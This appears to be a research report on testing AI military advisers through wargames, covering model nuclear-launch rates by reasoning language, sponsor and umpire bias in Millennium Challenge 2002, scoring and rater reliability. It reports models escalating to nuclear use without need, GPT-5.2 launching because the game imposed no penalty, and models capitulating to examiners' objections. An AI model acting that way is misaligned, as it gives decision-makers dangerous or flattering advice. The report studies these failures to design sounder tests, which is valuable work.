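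Each model made the decision 30 times in each of four languages, with Alpha losing, level or already winning. The table gives the share of runs in which each of four models launched, first for English and then for Japanese.

| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
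| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. In a further test, Touchent asked Sonnet the question in English, with Alpha winning. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The question was identical in both cases, so a faulty translation cannot explain the drop. When both the question and the reasoning were in Japanese, the rate was 7%.

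The instruction to reason in English itself had a large effect. Without it, Sonnet launched in only 40% of the English runs. A designer who added this instruction just so that staff could read the model's notes could more than double the rate of nuclear use.

The objective doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.2 launched when Alpha was winning. Alpha could guarantee a win by matching Beta's highest possible move, so launching did nothing more to achieve the stated goal. One of GPT-5.2's Japanese answers included the observation that the game had no penalty for launching. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same instructions and never launched in that situation, so the difference must come from the models.

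### Comparing the explanations

Panda and Reddie trace escalation to the texts models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because a threat works only if the enemy believes it. Officials voice their doubts in private, and those discussions probably never reach the training data.

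League and Dawson saw models repeat familiar history in another set of games, with France invading Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the game. Touchent's results also fit the training-text explanation, since Sonnet often raised moral concerns that the question had not mentioned when it reasoned in Japanese. Touchent attributes this to the way Japanese culture and vocabulary reflect the atomic bombings, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

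| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts full of threats | Launch rates changed with the language of reasoning in Touchent's test | The same model was restrained in some games and aggressive in others |
| A stated objective | Nuclear use began in League and Dawson's game once Red had one | GPT-5.2 launched in Touchent's game when its objective did not require it |
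| A menu of moves | Some models preferred milder answers that were not on the menu | Jensen and colleagues' models rarely chose nuclear use from a menu |
| A deadline | GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear rung in every deadline game in *AI Arms and Influence* | Claude's and Gemini's average level of escalation hardly changed |

These causes could act together. For example, a deadline might affect only a model with a goal it could miss. Training texts may supply the arguments for force while the game determines whether the model uses them, but this explanation is hard to test because it fits almost any result.

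### An experiment that could separate the causes

League and Dawson propose a factorial experiment, in which researchers run every combination of the features they want to compare. The experiment would use one scenario and one fixed version of one model. The model would choose its moves from a menu in half the runs and move freely in the other half. Within each half, it would receive a goal in some runs and set its own in the others. League and Dawson estimate that the experiment would take a few hundred runs.

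Adding a deadline to half the runs of each kind would make eight versions of the game. With 50 runs of each version, the researchers could compare 200 runs with a deadline to 200 without one, and reuse all 400 to compare goals and menus. The margin of error would be about 10 percentage points for each of these comparisons, and about twice that for a question such as whether deadlines matter more when the model has a goal.

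The versions would otherwise have to be alike. The stakes should be the same with and without a deadline, unlike in Payne's tournament. Players who set their own goals should not see a running score, because they might treat it as a goal. Judges would also need to rate free-form moves on the same scale as the menu options, without knowing which version produced each move.

This design could not test the training-text explanation, because the model would have learned from the same texts in all eight versions. To test it, researchers could take two copies of an open model, train one further on writing about restraint and negotiated settlements, and have both play the same games. They would also have to repeat the work with other models, since GPT-5.2 and Claude responded so differently to deadlines.

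### What an escalatory recommendation reveals

If the island's adviser recommends opening fire, the officials learn that this version of the model will recommend force under these instructions, despite its safety training. They do not learn how often it would do so if they worded the request differently. The recommendation is also weak evidence of whether force would work. Escalation gained territory in Payne's game, so a model that escalated may have been playing well by rules that left out most of the harm a nuclear war would do.

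A restrained answer is no easier to interpret. GPT-5.2 looked cautious in the games without a deadline, and its opponents wrongly judged it to be cautious. In two games with a deadline, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 struck.

Officials should not dismiss an escalatory recommendation just because a goal or a deadline prompted it. Governments give their advisers goals, and the blockade has a deadline because the island has 40 days' fuel. If the adviser recommends firing only when the request says that Blue must break the blockade before the fuel runs out, that is a serious problem, because a worried minister would probably phrase the request that way.

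## How sponsors and umpires shape results, and how to limit it

The sponsor who pays for a wargame can influence its test of an AI adviser's recommendation as much as a minister can change that recommendation by rewording the request. The sponsor usually chooses the question and later uses the findings. Umpires and control staff can also influence the test during play. Both kinds of influence are unusually well documented in Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise in which the Red team sank much of the Blue team's fleet and the controllers returned most of it to play.

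### Millennium Challenge 2002

Congress ordered the Millennium Challenge 2002 exercise, and U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It cost $250 million and combined 13,500 service members, some of them in live manoeuvres, with 42 linked computer models. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a plan for winning wars quickly by attacking an enemy's will and organisation instead of wearing down its forces. Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, wrote in the article *Millennium Challenge 2002* that the concept included operational net assessment, a study of the enemy as a system that would let commanders foresee the effects of their actions.

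General Buck Kernan, who led the command, said beforehand that Red could win. But an analysis plan quoted in Van Riper (2002), *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, and did not include rejecting it.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, which represented a rogue commander in a Gulf state. He already doubted the concepts and the command's fairness. In a 2001 game, controllers had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue never knew where they were. The command then reported to Congress that the game had supported its ideas. This account comes from *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which draws on interviews with senior officers on both sides.

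### The attack on the fleet

Blue opened with an ultimatum that Red could not accept. By the morning of 27 July, a second group of amphibious ships was entering the Gulf, and Van Riper saw no option but to strike first. He launched missiles from the shore, from merchant ships and from aircraft that kept radio silence. According to Zenko, Blue lost 19 ships, including the carrier, within about ten minutes.

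Blue had some warning of the attack. Red had rehearsed the day before with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and a Blue intelligence summary of 15 July had noted training for a near-simultaneous strike on a major ship. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, said he could see the attack coming and wondered why Blue's staff could not.

Kernan gave the command's explanation in a press briefing, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He described two faults in the simulation. The real ships had to stay in fixed training lanes close to the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match, so ships that would normally fight from beyond the horizon were within sight of the shore. The simulated defences also began firing at civilian traffic, so the staff switched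 some of the defences off.

Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a sceptical post on a naval blog, considers a reset the only sensible response to a victory won that way. It also repeats, without offering evidence, an analyst's claim that Van Riper cheated by summoning forces from nowhere. Van Riper says Red had to justify every capability it asked for.

His report includes a partial check on the simulation. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the damage, then learned that Blue's missiles had been unable to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. When he removed every hit by those missiles, the fleet lost one ship fewer, so that fault did not decide the battle. But his recalculation still placed the ships close to shore, where Kernan said they would never have been.

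In the report, Van Riper also lists small boats among the weapons that had minimal effects, which casts doubt on a popular version of the story in which swarms of speedboats destroyed the fleet.

### What the controllers changed

The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that they worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue. Kernan told Zenko that he had little choice, because paratroopers and marines were waiting to carry out a live landing. He had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours.

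On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Van Riper soon stepped down as commander but stayed on as an adviser. The table lists some of the limits on Red and Van Riper's rating of how much each one damaged the assessment.

| Limit on Red | Reason the controllers gave, or the circumstance | Damage, according to Van Riper |
|---|---|---|
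| No major attacks at night | Too few staff to run the exercise around the clock | Significant |
| No shooting down of aircraft bringing Blue's forces | The computer handling the deployment could not stop or change its run | Moderate to significant |
| No chemical weapons | Out of character for Red's commander; later, secrecy rules | Significant |
| Surrender two of four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four | Moderate |
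| Reveal the Red commander's location | Blue's sensors could not find him | Very significant |

Some press accounts exaggerate these limits. Jones writes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that Red could not initiate combat while Blue could. The instructions that Van Riper reproduces apply that rule to land forces during the night shift.

### Which claims the records support

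The command had a good reason to restore the ships, because thousands of troops had come to train and cancelling their landing over a simulated battle would have wasted their time. Kernan's aircraft deadline also explains why he would not let Red contaminate the landing area with chemicals. In a real war, he said, Blue would have waited or landed elsewhere.

The same defence doesn't apply to the last two rows of the table. Operational net assessment was supposed to tell Blue where to strike. When Blue could not find Red's commander, the controllers supplied his location, and Blue's special forces killed him on schedule on 9 August. Van Riper adds that staff later reworked an earlier raid to make it look as though the assessment's database had produced it. These interventions gave Blue the results that the assessment was meant to produce.

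Kernan denied at the September briefing that the command had preconceived anything. But the command's own final report, which was unavailable to the public for about a decade, supports Van Riper on this point. It says the controllers constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", which ensured a Blue victory.

His conclusion that the event could count only as a training exercise goes slightly too far. In the opening days, when Red still had some freedom, operational net assessment failed to warn Blue's staff of the attack. Cash said openly it had failed, and Kernan reported that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. The command therefore learned something from its defeat but gained no comparable evidence from its victory, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* reports that no concept received a failing grade.

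The attack exposed a possible weakness, but it didn't show that a real fleet would have sunk. The next step should have been to repeat the attack with the ships in realistic positions and their defences working.

### Japan's Midway game

People often compare Millennium Challenge with a game that Japan's navy played in May 1942, a month before the Battle of Midway. In the usual account, American land-based bombers attacked the Japanese carriers, and an umpire rolled dice and ruled that they had scored nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, cut the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi* but not the *Kaga*. The *Kaga* still reappeared in the next part of the game, which covered later invasions in the South Pacific. In the real battle, Japan lost both ships and two other carriers.

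The story comes mainly from *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan* (1955), by the former naval officers Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. Okumiya was the umpire who rolled the dice, so the account is first-hand, but he and Fuchida published it years after the defeat, when they had reason to blame their superiors. In *Shattered Sword* (2005), the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully found serious errors in Fuchida's version of the battle itself. Those errors are a reason to be cautious about the account of the game too, though they don't show that the reversal never happened.

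Even if the account is accurate, Ugaki's first ruling may have been reasonable. In the battle, aircraft based on Midway hit no carriers, and dive-bombers from American carriers did the fatal damage, so three hits were closer to what happened than nine. Bringing back the *Kaga* also made sense for rehearsing the later invasions, as refloating Blue's ships did for the landing in 2002. In either case, it would be a mistake to treat what happened after the reset as evidence that the plan was safe.

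### The umpire as the dominant player

These reversals are easy to spot because somebody overruled an existing result, but an umpire has just as much influence when ruling for the first time. Downes-Martin argues that the usual methods of adjudication become unreliable when a game explores a new kind of problem with little experience or data to draw on. He blames this partly on designers who overlook how much umpires dominate the game, and partly on the choice to treat the players' decisions as the game's main product.

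In a six-turn blockade game with one order per side each turn, Blue and Red make six decisions each and the umpire makes twelve rulings. Every later decision depends on those rulings. If the umpire says the shipowners have withdrawn and Blue then abandons the convoys, Blue's choice mostly reflects what the umpire believes about shipowners and is little evidence of whether convoys work.

The tester should record the umpires' decisions and reasons as carefully as the players'. Replacing a human umpire with a language model doesn't stop umpires from shaping results, since AI umpires can disagree with one another and with their own earlier rulings. A model may also seem more neutral than an officer whose career everyone in the room knows about.

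### Influence before and after play

A sponsor who wants a particular answer can usually get it by choosing the question, without overruling anybody. Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, writes that sponsors too often arrive with a preconceived answer to promote. For the blockade, an office that favours convoys could ask how many escorts the convoys need. The game would then produce a useful number without testing the inspection plan.

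To find out what a sponsor actually wants, Downes-Martin asks four questions in order: what do you want, why do you want it, why don't you have it, and when are you leaving your post? The third tends to bring out hidden agendas and earlier failures. The fourth shows how much time is available, because a finding has little effect once the officer who wanted it has moved on. He asks the sponsor in person. Once, a sponsor's staff told him the top objective, and the sponsor then flatly contradicted them.

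The scenario can also favour one side. In Millennium Challenge, Blue's forces were already in the Gulf when play began, and the controllers had not let Red lay mines or attack ships to slow Blue's arrival. Blue also had weapons that did not yet exist. Van Riper calculated that Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have had, even if the first 50 of a new type had arrived a year early.

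Participants can affect a game by whom they include or exclude. In 2002, Blue's press officer kept two people playing hostile journalists out of his briefings, so Blue faced fewer awkward questions. Senior players can do more damage. Downes-Martin watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game while leading one of its cells, which spoiled the results for the serving four-star officer who sponsored it.

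The summary is the last opportunity to change a finding, and it is often all that a minister reads. According to Jones, the official report on Millennium Challenge called the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful". Even well-meant guidance can encourage people to change findings in this way. The working group led by Downes-Martin and colleagues listed dealing with "unintended negative lessons", so that participants do not take them away, as a feature of good games. That makes sense when a game has taught officers something false, but in a test of advice an unintended negative lesson may be the most valuable result.

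### What government auditors found

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reviewed the Department of Defense's wargaming in *Defense Analysis* (2023). It used data from 2017 to 2021, observed games and interviewed officials. The department runs its own games and also buys them from contractors and federally funded research centres. These providers differ in independence, expertise and access to information. The auditors found that the department had not assessed the risks of relying on outside providers. They also found barriers to sharing game data and no standard qualifications for the people who run games.

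The department accepted all ten recommendations. GAO's follow-up lists seven as open, with no recent progress reported as of December 2025. The three closed recommendations concern training and qualifications in the Navy, Air Force and Space Force. All five addressed to the department as a whole remain open, including the assessment of providers and a master calendar of planned games.

Without a calendar of games, an outsider cannot tell how many a sponsor has paid for. A sponsor could commission several and circulate only the one its plan won. GAO did not report finding this, and its review is about management rather than rigged results. *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022), from the think tank CNAS, says many games lead to reports shaped by institutional and personal bias.

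### When the sponsor sells the adviser or wants its plan

Two obvious sponsors for tests of AI advice have a stake in the result. The company that sells the model wants a good result to show customers, and the office that has already adopted the model's plan needs approval for it. There is little published evidence on how either behaves as a wargame sponsor, but their incentives resemble those of Joint Forces Command in 2002.

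A vendor can influence results in some ways that a military command can't. It can play the game privately before the official test and adjust the model or its instructions until the convoys get through. It may also supply the models that play Red and umpire, and private runs cost it very little. If plan A succeeds in half of all games, a vendor that plays five and publishes the best has a 97% chance of at least one success. Registering every run before it starts, as GAO's calendar would do for whole games, would reveal the four unpublished runs.

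An office that wants approval can also influence the result in subtler ways. It can define failure so that an exchange of fire counts but an empty fuel depot does not, or schedule the test for the week before the decision, when a bad result would come too late to affect it. The office may do this in good faith. Downes-Martin and colleagues thought that deceptive games were, at best, produced by people who believed they were right and wanted to avoid anything that might contradict them.

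To protect against this, Downes-Martin mainly recommends that the game's director have no career stake in the outcome, that the sponsor not control the funding, and that the director's superiors support any refusal to change the game. For the blockade game, a body that neither bought the model nor wrote the plan could control the budget and appoint the director.

### Safeguards, from planning to publication

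Before play, the tester writes the rules and stopping conditions, and the sponsor signs them. They should cover what happens if Blue loses early, so that nobody has to decide this while troops are waiting. In the blockade, a run ends as soon as the plan meets the agreed definition of failure, or after the last turn. An early loss stands, and any further play counts as a new run. The rules should also list outside constraints. Kernan complained that Van Riper did not know about many of these, but also suspected Van Riper of exploiting the timetable. With a written rule, Red would have known which moves the live exercise could not accommodate, and readers would have known which threats the game had left out.

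The Red cell must also be independent. Only its commander should be able to give it orders, and both sides should meet the same standard of proof for the weapons they claim. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend putting sponsors on the Red side, where they have a reason to look for flaws, and never letting them play Blue or umpire. This would work less well with a vendor, whose engineers could lose a sale by finding a flaw. The engineers could instead advise Red on how the model tends to behave while an outsider leads the cell. The outsider need not be neutral. Van Riper's doubts made him a determined opponent, though they are also a reason for someone else to check his account of the game.

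During play, the staff log every outcome that anybody overrules. Each entry gives the result under the rules, the result that replaced it, who ordered the change, the reason, and the likely effect on the claim being tested. Much of Van Riper's report is such a log, but he wrote it as the aggrieved party, so readers had to decide whether to trust him. A log that the director keeps during play, with Red and Blue both initialling the entries, would be harder to dismiss. It can't stop a superior who insists on a change. If a director is directly ordered to make one, Downes-Martin advises explaining the damage, documenting the source of the change and its effects, and then complying. Readers can then at least disregard the results from that point on.

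Training and testing also need separate controllers, because the two aims conflict as soon as Blue loses. In 2002, one control organisation had to both keep the troops busy and judge the concepts. With two controllers, the testing controller could have recorded the defeat and continued the war in simulation from there, while the training controller restored the ships for the landing. Kernan said he would prefer to test concepts in simulation, where staff can stop, reset and repeat. Separating training from testing is usually easy for AI advice, since few tests of a plan need live troops, but it matters when officers attend a game partly to learn how to use the model.

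Finally, the report should include the dissent. Van Riper gave six copies of his criticisms to senior leaders at the command and, according to Zenko, never received a response. The document stayed classified until 2024, when the government released a redacted version 11 years after Jones requested it. Under guidance on seminar wargames from opanalytics.ca, writers should point out remaining disagreements, because participants outside the consensus may otherwise feel that the process was meant to secure an endorsement. For the blockade, Red's commander and any dissenting umpire should each have a few pages in the main report that the sponsor cannot edit. If some of it must stay secret, someone other than the sponsor should decide which parts, and the minister should get the full text before deciding whether to send the convoys.

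## Defining success and scoring the options

A minister who gets the full report, including any dissent, still has to decide which plan did better. The blockade test so far only counts failures, so it scores a skirmish that hurts nobody the same as a battle that kills 300, and a plan that fills the depots the same as one that leaves a day's fuel. Most testers will want finer measures, but every such measure leaves something out.

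### What each measure leaves out

American military staffs already judge options on several criteria. In the Marine Corps University training page *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, the commander names six before the wargame: tempo, risk, ease of supply, political and international considerations, effect on the enemy's main sources of strength, and likely friendly casualties. Staff can count casualties after a run, but someone has to judge the political effects.

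| Measure | In the blockade | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Victory conditions | Fuel in store on day 60 and no exchange of fire | How narrowly the plan succeeded, and at what cost |
| Losses | Ships sunk and people killed | What the losses achieved, and harm to anyone the staff did not count |
| Objectives met | Port open, 20 days' fuel in store, allies still committed | Objectives nobody listed, and which ones matter most |
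| Expert rating of the final position | Specialists mark the situation on day 60 out of 100 | How much luck it took to get there |
| Rating of the reasoning | Specialists mark the adviser's argument | Whether the plan works |

Measures of results cover only the period played in the game. By day 60 the convoys may have delivered more fuel, but the allied navy cannot escort tankers indefinitely, and Red may spend the next year arming its coastguard. Inspections could also cause problems later by establishing that Red has a say in what enters the island's ports. The tester can ask expert raters what the island's situation will be in a year, but their answer is a forecast, not a result of the game.

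The score leaves out third parties, such as the tankers' foreign crews, unless somebody adds a measure of their losses. The tester can list everyone the plans affect and mark those whose losses no measure covers.

In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, a guide on the U.S. Army's website to choosing between plans, Brender (2025) deliberately leaves out factors that staff cannot quantify, such as public sentiment and enemy resolve, on the grounds that combat affects them only indirectly. That may suit an attack on an enemy battalion, but the blockade depends on whether shipowners and governments lose their nerve, so a score that omits such factors would miss most of the dispute.

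### How the weights can decide the winner

Suppose the tester converts the results into three scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

| Plan | Goods delivered | Lives spared | Escalation avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (convoys) | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| B (inspections) | 55 | 85 | 75 |

The tester multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results to get one total for each plan. An energy ministry might choose weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Plan A then gets 48 + 8 + 10 = 66 and plan B gets 33 + 17 + 15 = 65. A foreign ministry might prefer 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which gives plan A 59 and plan B 70. The ministries disagree about what the island's priorities should be, and a game cannot settle that disagreement.

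But the tester can show where the ranking flips. If lives and escalation share the remaining weight equally, the plans tie when goods get about 58% of the total. Plan A can win only if goods get more than half of the total weight, and above about 64% it wins however the ministries divide the rest. The minister can then ask people to debate whether delivering goods matters more than saving lives and avoiding escalation combined.

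The government should fix the weight of each criterion before play, just as it fixes the definition of failure. In Brender's method, the planner sets the weights after the wargame. Risks to the mission must count for more than risks to the force, but how much more is "completely at the planner's discretion". In a test of advice, a sponsor could use that discretion to choose weights that favor the plan it wants. *MA-Bench*, which marks language models' analyses of military situations against a list of requirements, declares and freezes its weights before each run.

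Fixing the weights does not help if someone can still change the scales. Suppose the tester decides that the island needs a goods score of at least 50 to survive, and rescales the range from 50 to 100 so that it runs from 0 to 100. Plan A's goods score falls from 80 to 60 and plan B's from 55 to 10. Under the foreign ministry's weights, plan B's lead shrinks from eleven points to one, although the same tankers arrived. The tester therefore also has to write down what 0 and 100 mean on each scale before play.

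Some staffs avoid scales by ranking the plans. In Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison*, staff rank the options on each criterion and add up the ranks, and the lowest total wins. Plan B would win with a total of 4 against 5, and the totals would be the same if it delivered no goods. Weighting the criteria can introduce further errors. Schropfer, an Army captain writing in *Army Chemical Review*, describes badly weighted criteria as a common mistake that gives staffs incorrect results.

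The report should give the score for each measure separately, even if it also gives a total. In MA-Bench, GPT-6 Astra made the fewest of the errors that the designers had listed in advance, but ranked only fifth for how much of the necessary analysis it covered. A commander more worried about false statements would choose a different model from one more worried about omissions.

### An average can hide a catastrophe

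Suppose the tester plays each plan 20 times and scores each run out of 100. Plan A scores 80 in nineteen runs and 0 in the other, when a collision leads to war. Plan B scores 70 every time. Plan A has the better average, 76 to 70, but a government that will face this crisis only once may still prefer plan B, because nineteen good outcomes in a game would not make up for a real war.

A scale that stops at zero makes this worse. If one run in twenty ends in a war that kills 40,000 people, plan A loses only 80 points in that run. If the scale allowed negative scores, plan A would lose its lead once the tester scored the war below −120. MA-Bench allows scores below zero for a similar reason, because a floor would hide the damaging errors its negative marks are meant to catch.

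It is hard to score a war honestly, so a limit on wars may work better than a weight. For example, the government could decide before play to reject any plan that leads to war in more than one run, however much fuel it delivers. The report should also list every run's score and identify the worst. Comparing the two plans' worst scores requires the same number of runs for each, because the worst score tends to get worse as runs accumulate. Even then, a plan with a one-in-fifty chance of war in each run would get through 20 runs without a war about two-thirds of the time.

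### Scoring the result or the reasoning

A bad plan can succeed by luck, so a tester may want to mark the adviser's argument as well. Raters find this hard to do fairly once they know how the plan turned out. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a 1988 experiment that had used only 20 people, this time with 692 people online. Participants judged the decision to give a man a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Those who read that the operation succeeded rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than those who read that it failed, a large effect. The bias appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count. Officers judging convoys may be less susceptible, but the tester can easily avoid the problem by having raters mark the reasoning before play starts.

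The opposite danger is a recommendation that reads well but does not work. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team used Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o. Donovan's plan looked valid, but thirty minutes into play the team realised it ignored resource limits. One player still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. A supply officer could probably have found the fault by reading the plan, but a panel marking the plan for its logic might have missed it.

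Omissions are harder for raters to spot than errors. In an exercise earlier that month about a Chinese cyberattack, students left Taiwan out of their policy proposals, and Donovan did not raise it. A rater who had also forgotten Taiwan would not have marked them down for it. To catch such gaps, MA-Bench's experts listed in advance what a competent staff should notice, writing 1,257 requirements for ten invented crises. The best of twenty models, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of them. Models met 58% of the positive requirements when one document stated the answer, but 33% when they had to infer it. About 60% of the failures on positive requirements were outright omissions.

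This approach is only as good as the list, and the same is true of the doctrine rubrics in programs that check plans. MA-Bench acknowledges that it has not yet shown that a higher score means a better analysis, and that it had no briefs by human staffs for comparison. Testers should therefore record reasoning scores alongside game results. If a plan scores well but fails in most runs, either the raters missed a flaw or the umpire invented one, and the testers need to find out which happened.

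### The Army War College's oral examination

*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes how the college assessed AI models' strategic reasoning with the oral examination that its students, who are senior officers, take after their core courses. When students take it, examiners who have not taught them choose three questions from a list of twelve that the students have already seen. The student answers each for five minutes and then faces ten minutes of follow-up questions. Answers must combine ideas from at least two courses and include historical or current examples.

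In February and March 2026, three panels examined four models by voice, using two or three questions from the same list. The models had no course materials. Sessions lasted from 15 minutes to an hour, and examiners asked follow-up questions as they would with a student. They graded independently before deliberating, using three equally weighted categories:

- Integration of course concepts: how well the answer combines ideas from across the curriculum.
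- Strategic thinking: whether the examinee reasons soundly, takes a strategic perspective and deals with other viewpoints.
- Communication: whether the answer is clear, concise and organised, with relevant examples.

| Model | Mean grade (maximum 4.33) | Letter | Range of scores | Number of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | A | 3.33–4.33 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 2.67–3.67 | 15 |
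| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | B+ | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |

All four models passed on their combined grades. But students must earn at least a B in every category, and ChatGPT would not have met that standard because its lowest score was a B−.

Claude's lead was statistically significant, but the test probably overstates the certainty because the 57 scores were not independent. They came from only eight examiners, who marked the same performance in several categories. Claude's lead with all three panels is more convincing evidence. Some of the gap also reflects the voice software. Gemini's speech became garbled after 10 to 15 minutes, and examiners lowered its grades as its answers got worse.

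The examination is weak evidence of whether a model's plan would work. Boyce and colleagues describe it as a test of whether students grasp strategic frameworks, not of decisions with serious consequences. In the follow-up questions, all the models tended to give way under challenge, which is a weakness in an adviser. Claude answered an objection about a planning error with "Of course. You're right." Giving way is sensible when the examiner has found a real mistake, but an adviser that also gives way to bad objections would end up recommending whatever the minister already preferred. A tester could check for this by raising one sound objection and one unsound one, and seeing whether the adviser drops its original plan both times.

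### How far expert raters agree

The examiners' opinions of the models ranged from "barely passing" to among the best students in five years. One examiner gave grades that averaged in the A range, but predicted below-average or failing grades in a survey afterwards. Boyce and colleagues recommend calibrating examiners before repeating the study.

Calibrating raters may not be enough to make their scores reliable. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people mark 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a rubric based on American intelligence standards. Although the raters first spent two hours practising and settling differences, the reliability of a single rater's total was only 0.37, on a scale where 1 means the marks reflect differences between the reports and not between the raters. Averaging three raters' totals raised reliability to 0.61, and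 averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90.

Dropping the criterion on the use of visual information helped three raters almost as much as doubling their number, so a tester should try out the rubric before recruiting more raters. The raters were humanities graduates and doctoral candidates, not intelligence analysts, but the problems were also simpler than real ones. Marcoci and colleagues left open whether well-reasoned reports contain more accurate predictions.

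Experienced planners disagree too, even about narrow questions. When four qualified military planners gave pass-or-fail verdicts on the same 190 items for MA-Bench, they split two against two on 26 of them. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They would probably agree less about whether a whole plan was good, since nobody could write a pass condition for that.

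### Hiding which plan came from an AI

All eight War College examiners knew they were grading AI systems. The one occasional user of language models found them better than expected, while frequent users rated them below average. With so few examiners this may be chance, but Boyce and colleagues suggest that future examiners grade anonymous transcripts. Anonymity would also help when a model happens to name an examiner. Claude, asked for the key thinkers behind American counterinsurgency strategy in Iraq, included Nagl, who sat on a panel.

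*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes a more careful comparison that used CADET, a rule-based planning program. Nine officers, mostly on active duty, graded detailed plans for five brigade attacks without knowing who or what had produced them. Half the plans came from human staffs and half from CADET, with light editing by a retired officer. The experimenters also made a disguised copy of each plan, tidying the spelling and abbreviations in the human plans to make them look computer-made and adding spelling mistakes and inconsistencies to CADET's. No officer saw two plans for the same attack.

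Human plans averaged 4.4 out of 10 and CADET's 4.2, and the officers showed no bias against plans that looked computer-made. Individual grades had a standard deviation of about 2, so 36 gradings would leave a margin of error of roughly 1.3 points either way, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in quality. The disguise was also incomplete because CADET's plans were unusually detailed, which some officers disliked. Nobody played the plans against an enemy, so the grades measure how the plans looked to experienced readers.

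*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) examines whether language models help people plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and its rating procedure also suits other plans. Two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether a model had helped. If their scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale, one or two more experts rated the plan.

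For the blockade, an editor could put both plans in the same format, and two naval officers and two people from shipping or diplomacy could then mark them in this way before play. The report should print every mark as well as the average, so that the minister can see whether the shipping experts disagreed with the naval officers.

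## How much results vary between runs and how many runs are enough

A plan that scores 80 in one run may score 50 in the next, even if the plan and the rules stay the same. To say that plan A is better than plan B, the tester has to show that the gap between their scores is larger than chance would explain.

### Where the variation comes from

Some of the best public evidence comes from *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), which describes 24 runs of a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, conducted for the think tank CSIS. Fixed rules and dice determined the results of combat, and most runs covered about three weeks of war.

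Dice are the most obvious source of variation. In one example from the rules, Chinese bombers fire four salvoes of missiles at three American warships, and the staff roll a 20-sided die for each salvo. A roll of 1 to 6 means no hits, and a 20 destroys the whole group. The ships would escape without a hit in fewer than 1% of such attacks, and at least one 20 would come up in about 19%. Luck tends to average out over hundreds of rolls but matters far more in a game like the blockade, where a few events decide the result.

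Results also vary with the players' choices. One China player tried to defend the Chinese coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the invasion fleet in the first turn. China did much better in runs where its players chose other strategies, so a study that stopped after that game would have been badly misleading. Umpires who rule by judgement add variation even when the moves are identical, as Epstein's repeat rulings showed.

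A wargame's designers choose its starting assumptions. Cancian and colleagues identified 25 uncertain ones, such as whether Japan would let American aircraft fight from bases there. If each has two possible values, the game has more than 33.5 million (2^25) possible versions.

Language models add another source of variation. They usually pick each word or part of a word with some randomness, so the same briefing can lead to different orders in different runs.

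### What three sets of Taiwan games found

The CSIS team later added nuclear weapons to the invasion game in *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024) and then studied a blockade in *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025).

| Game | Runs | What the designers varied | How the results spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | 24 | Assumptions about allies, timing, weapons and competence | From the loss of China's fleet within days to the fall of Taipei after ten weeks |
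| Invasion with nuclear weapons | 15 | American permission to strike mainland China, and China's nuclear posture | Five Chinese withdrawals, five ceasefires with China holding part of Taiwan, three large nuclear exchanges, one return to the status quo and one unresolved |
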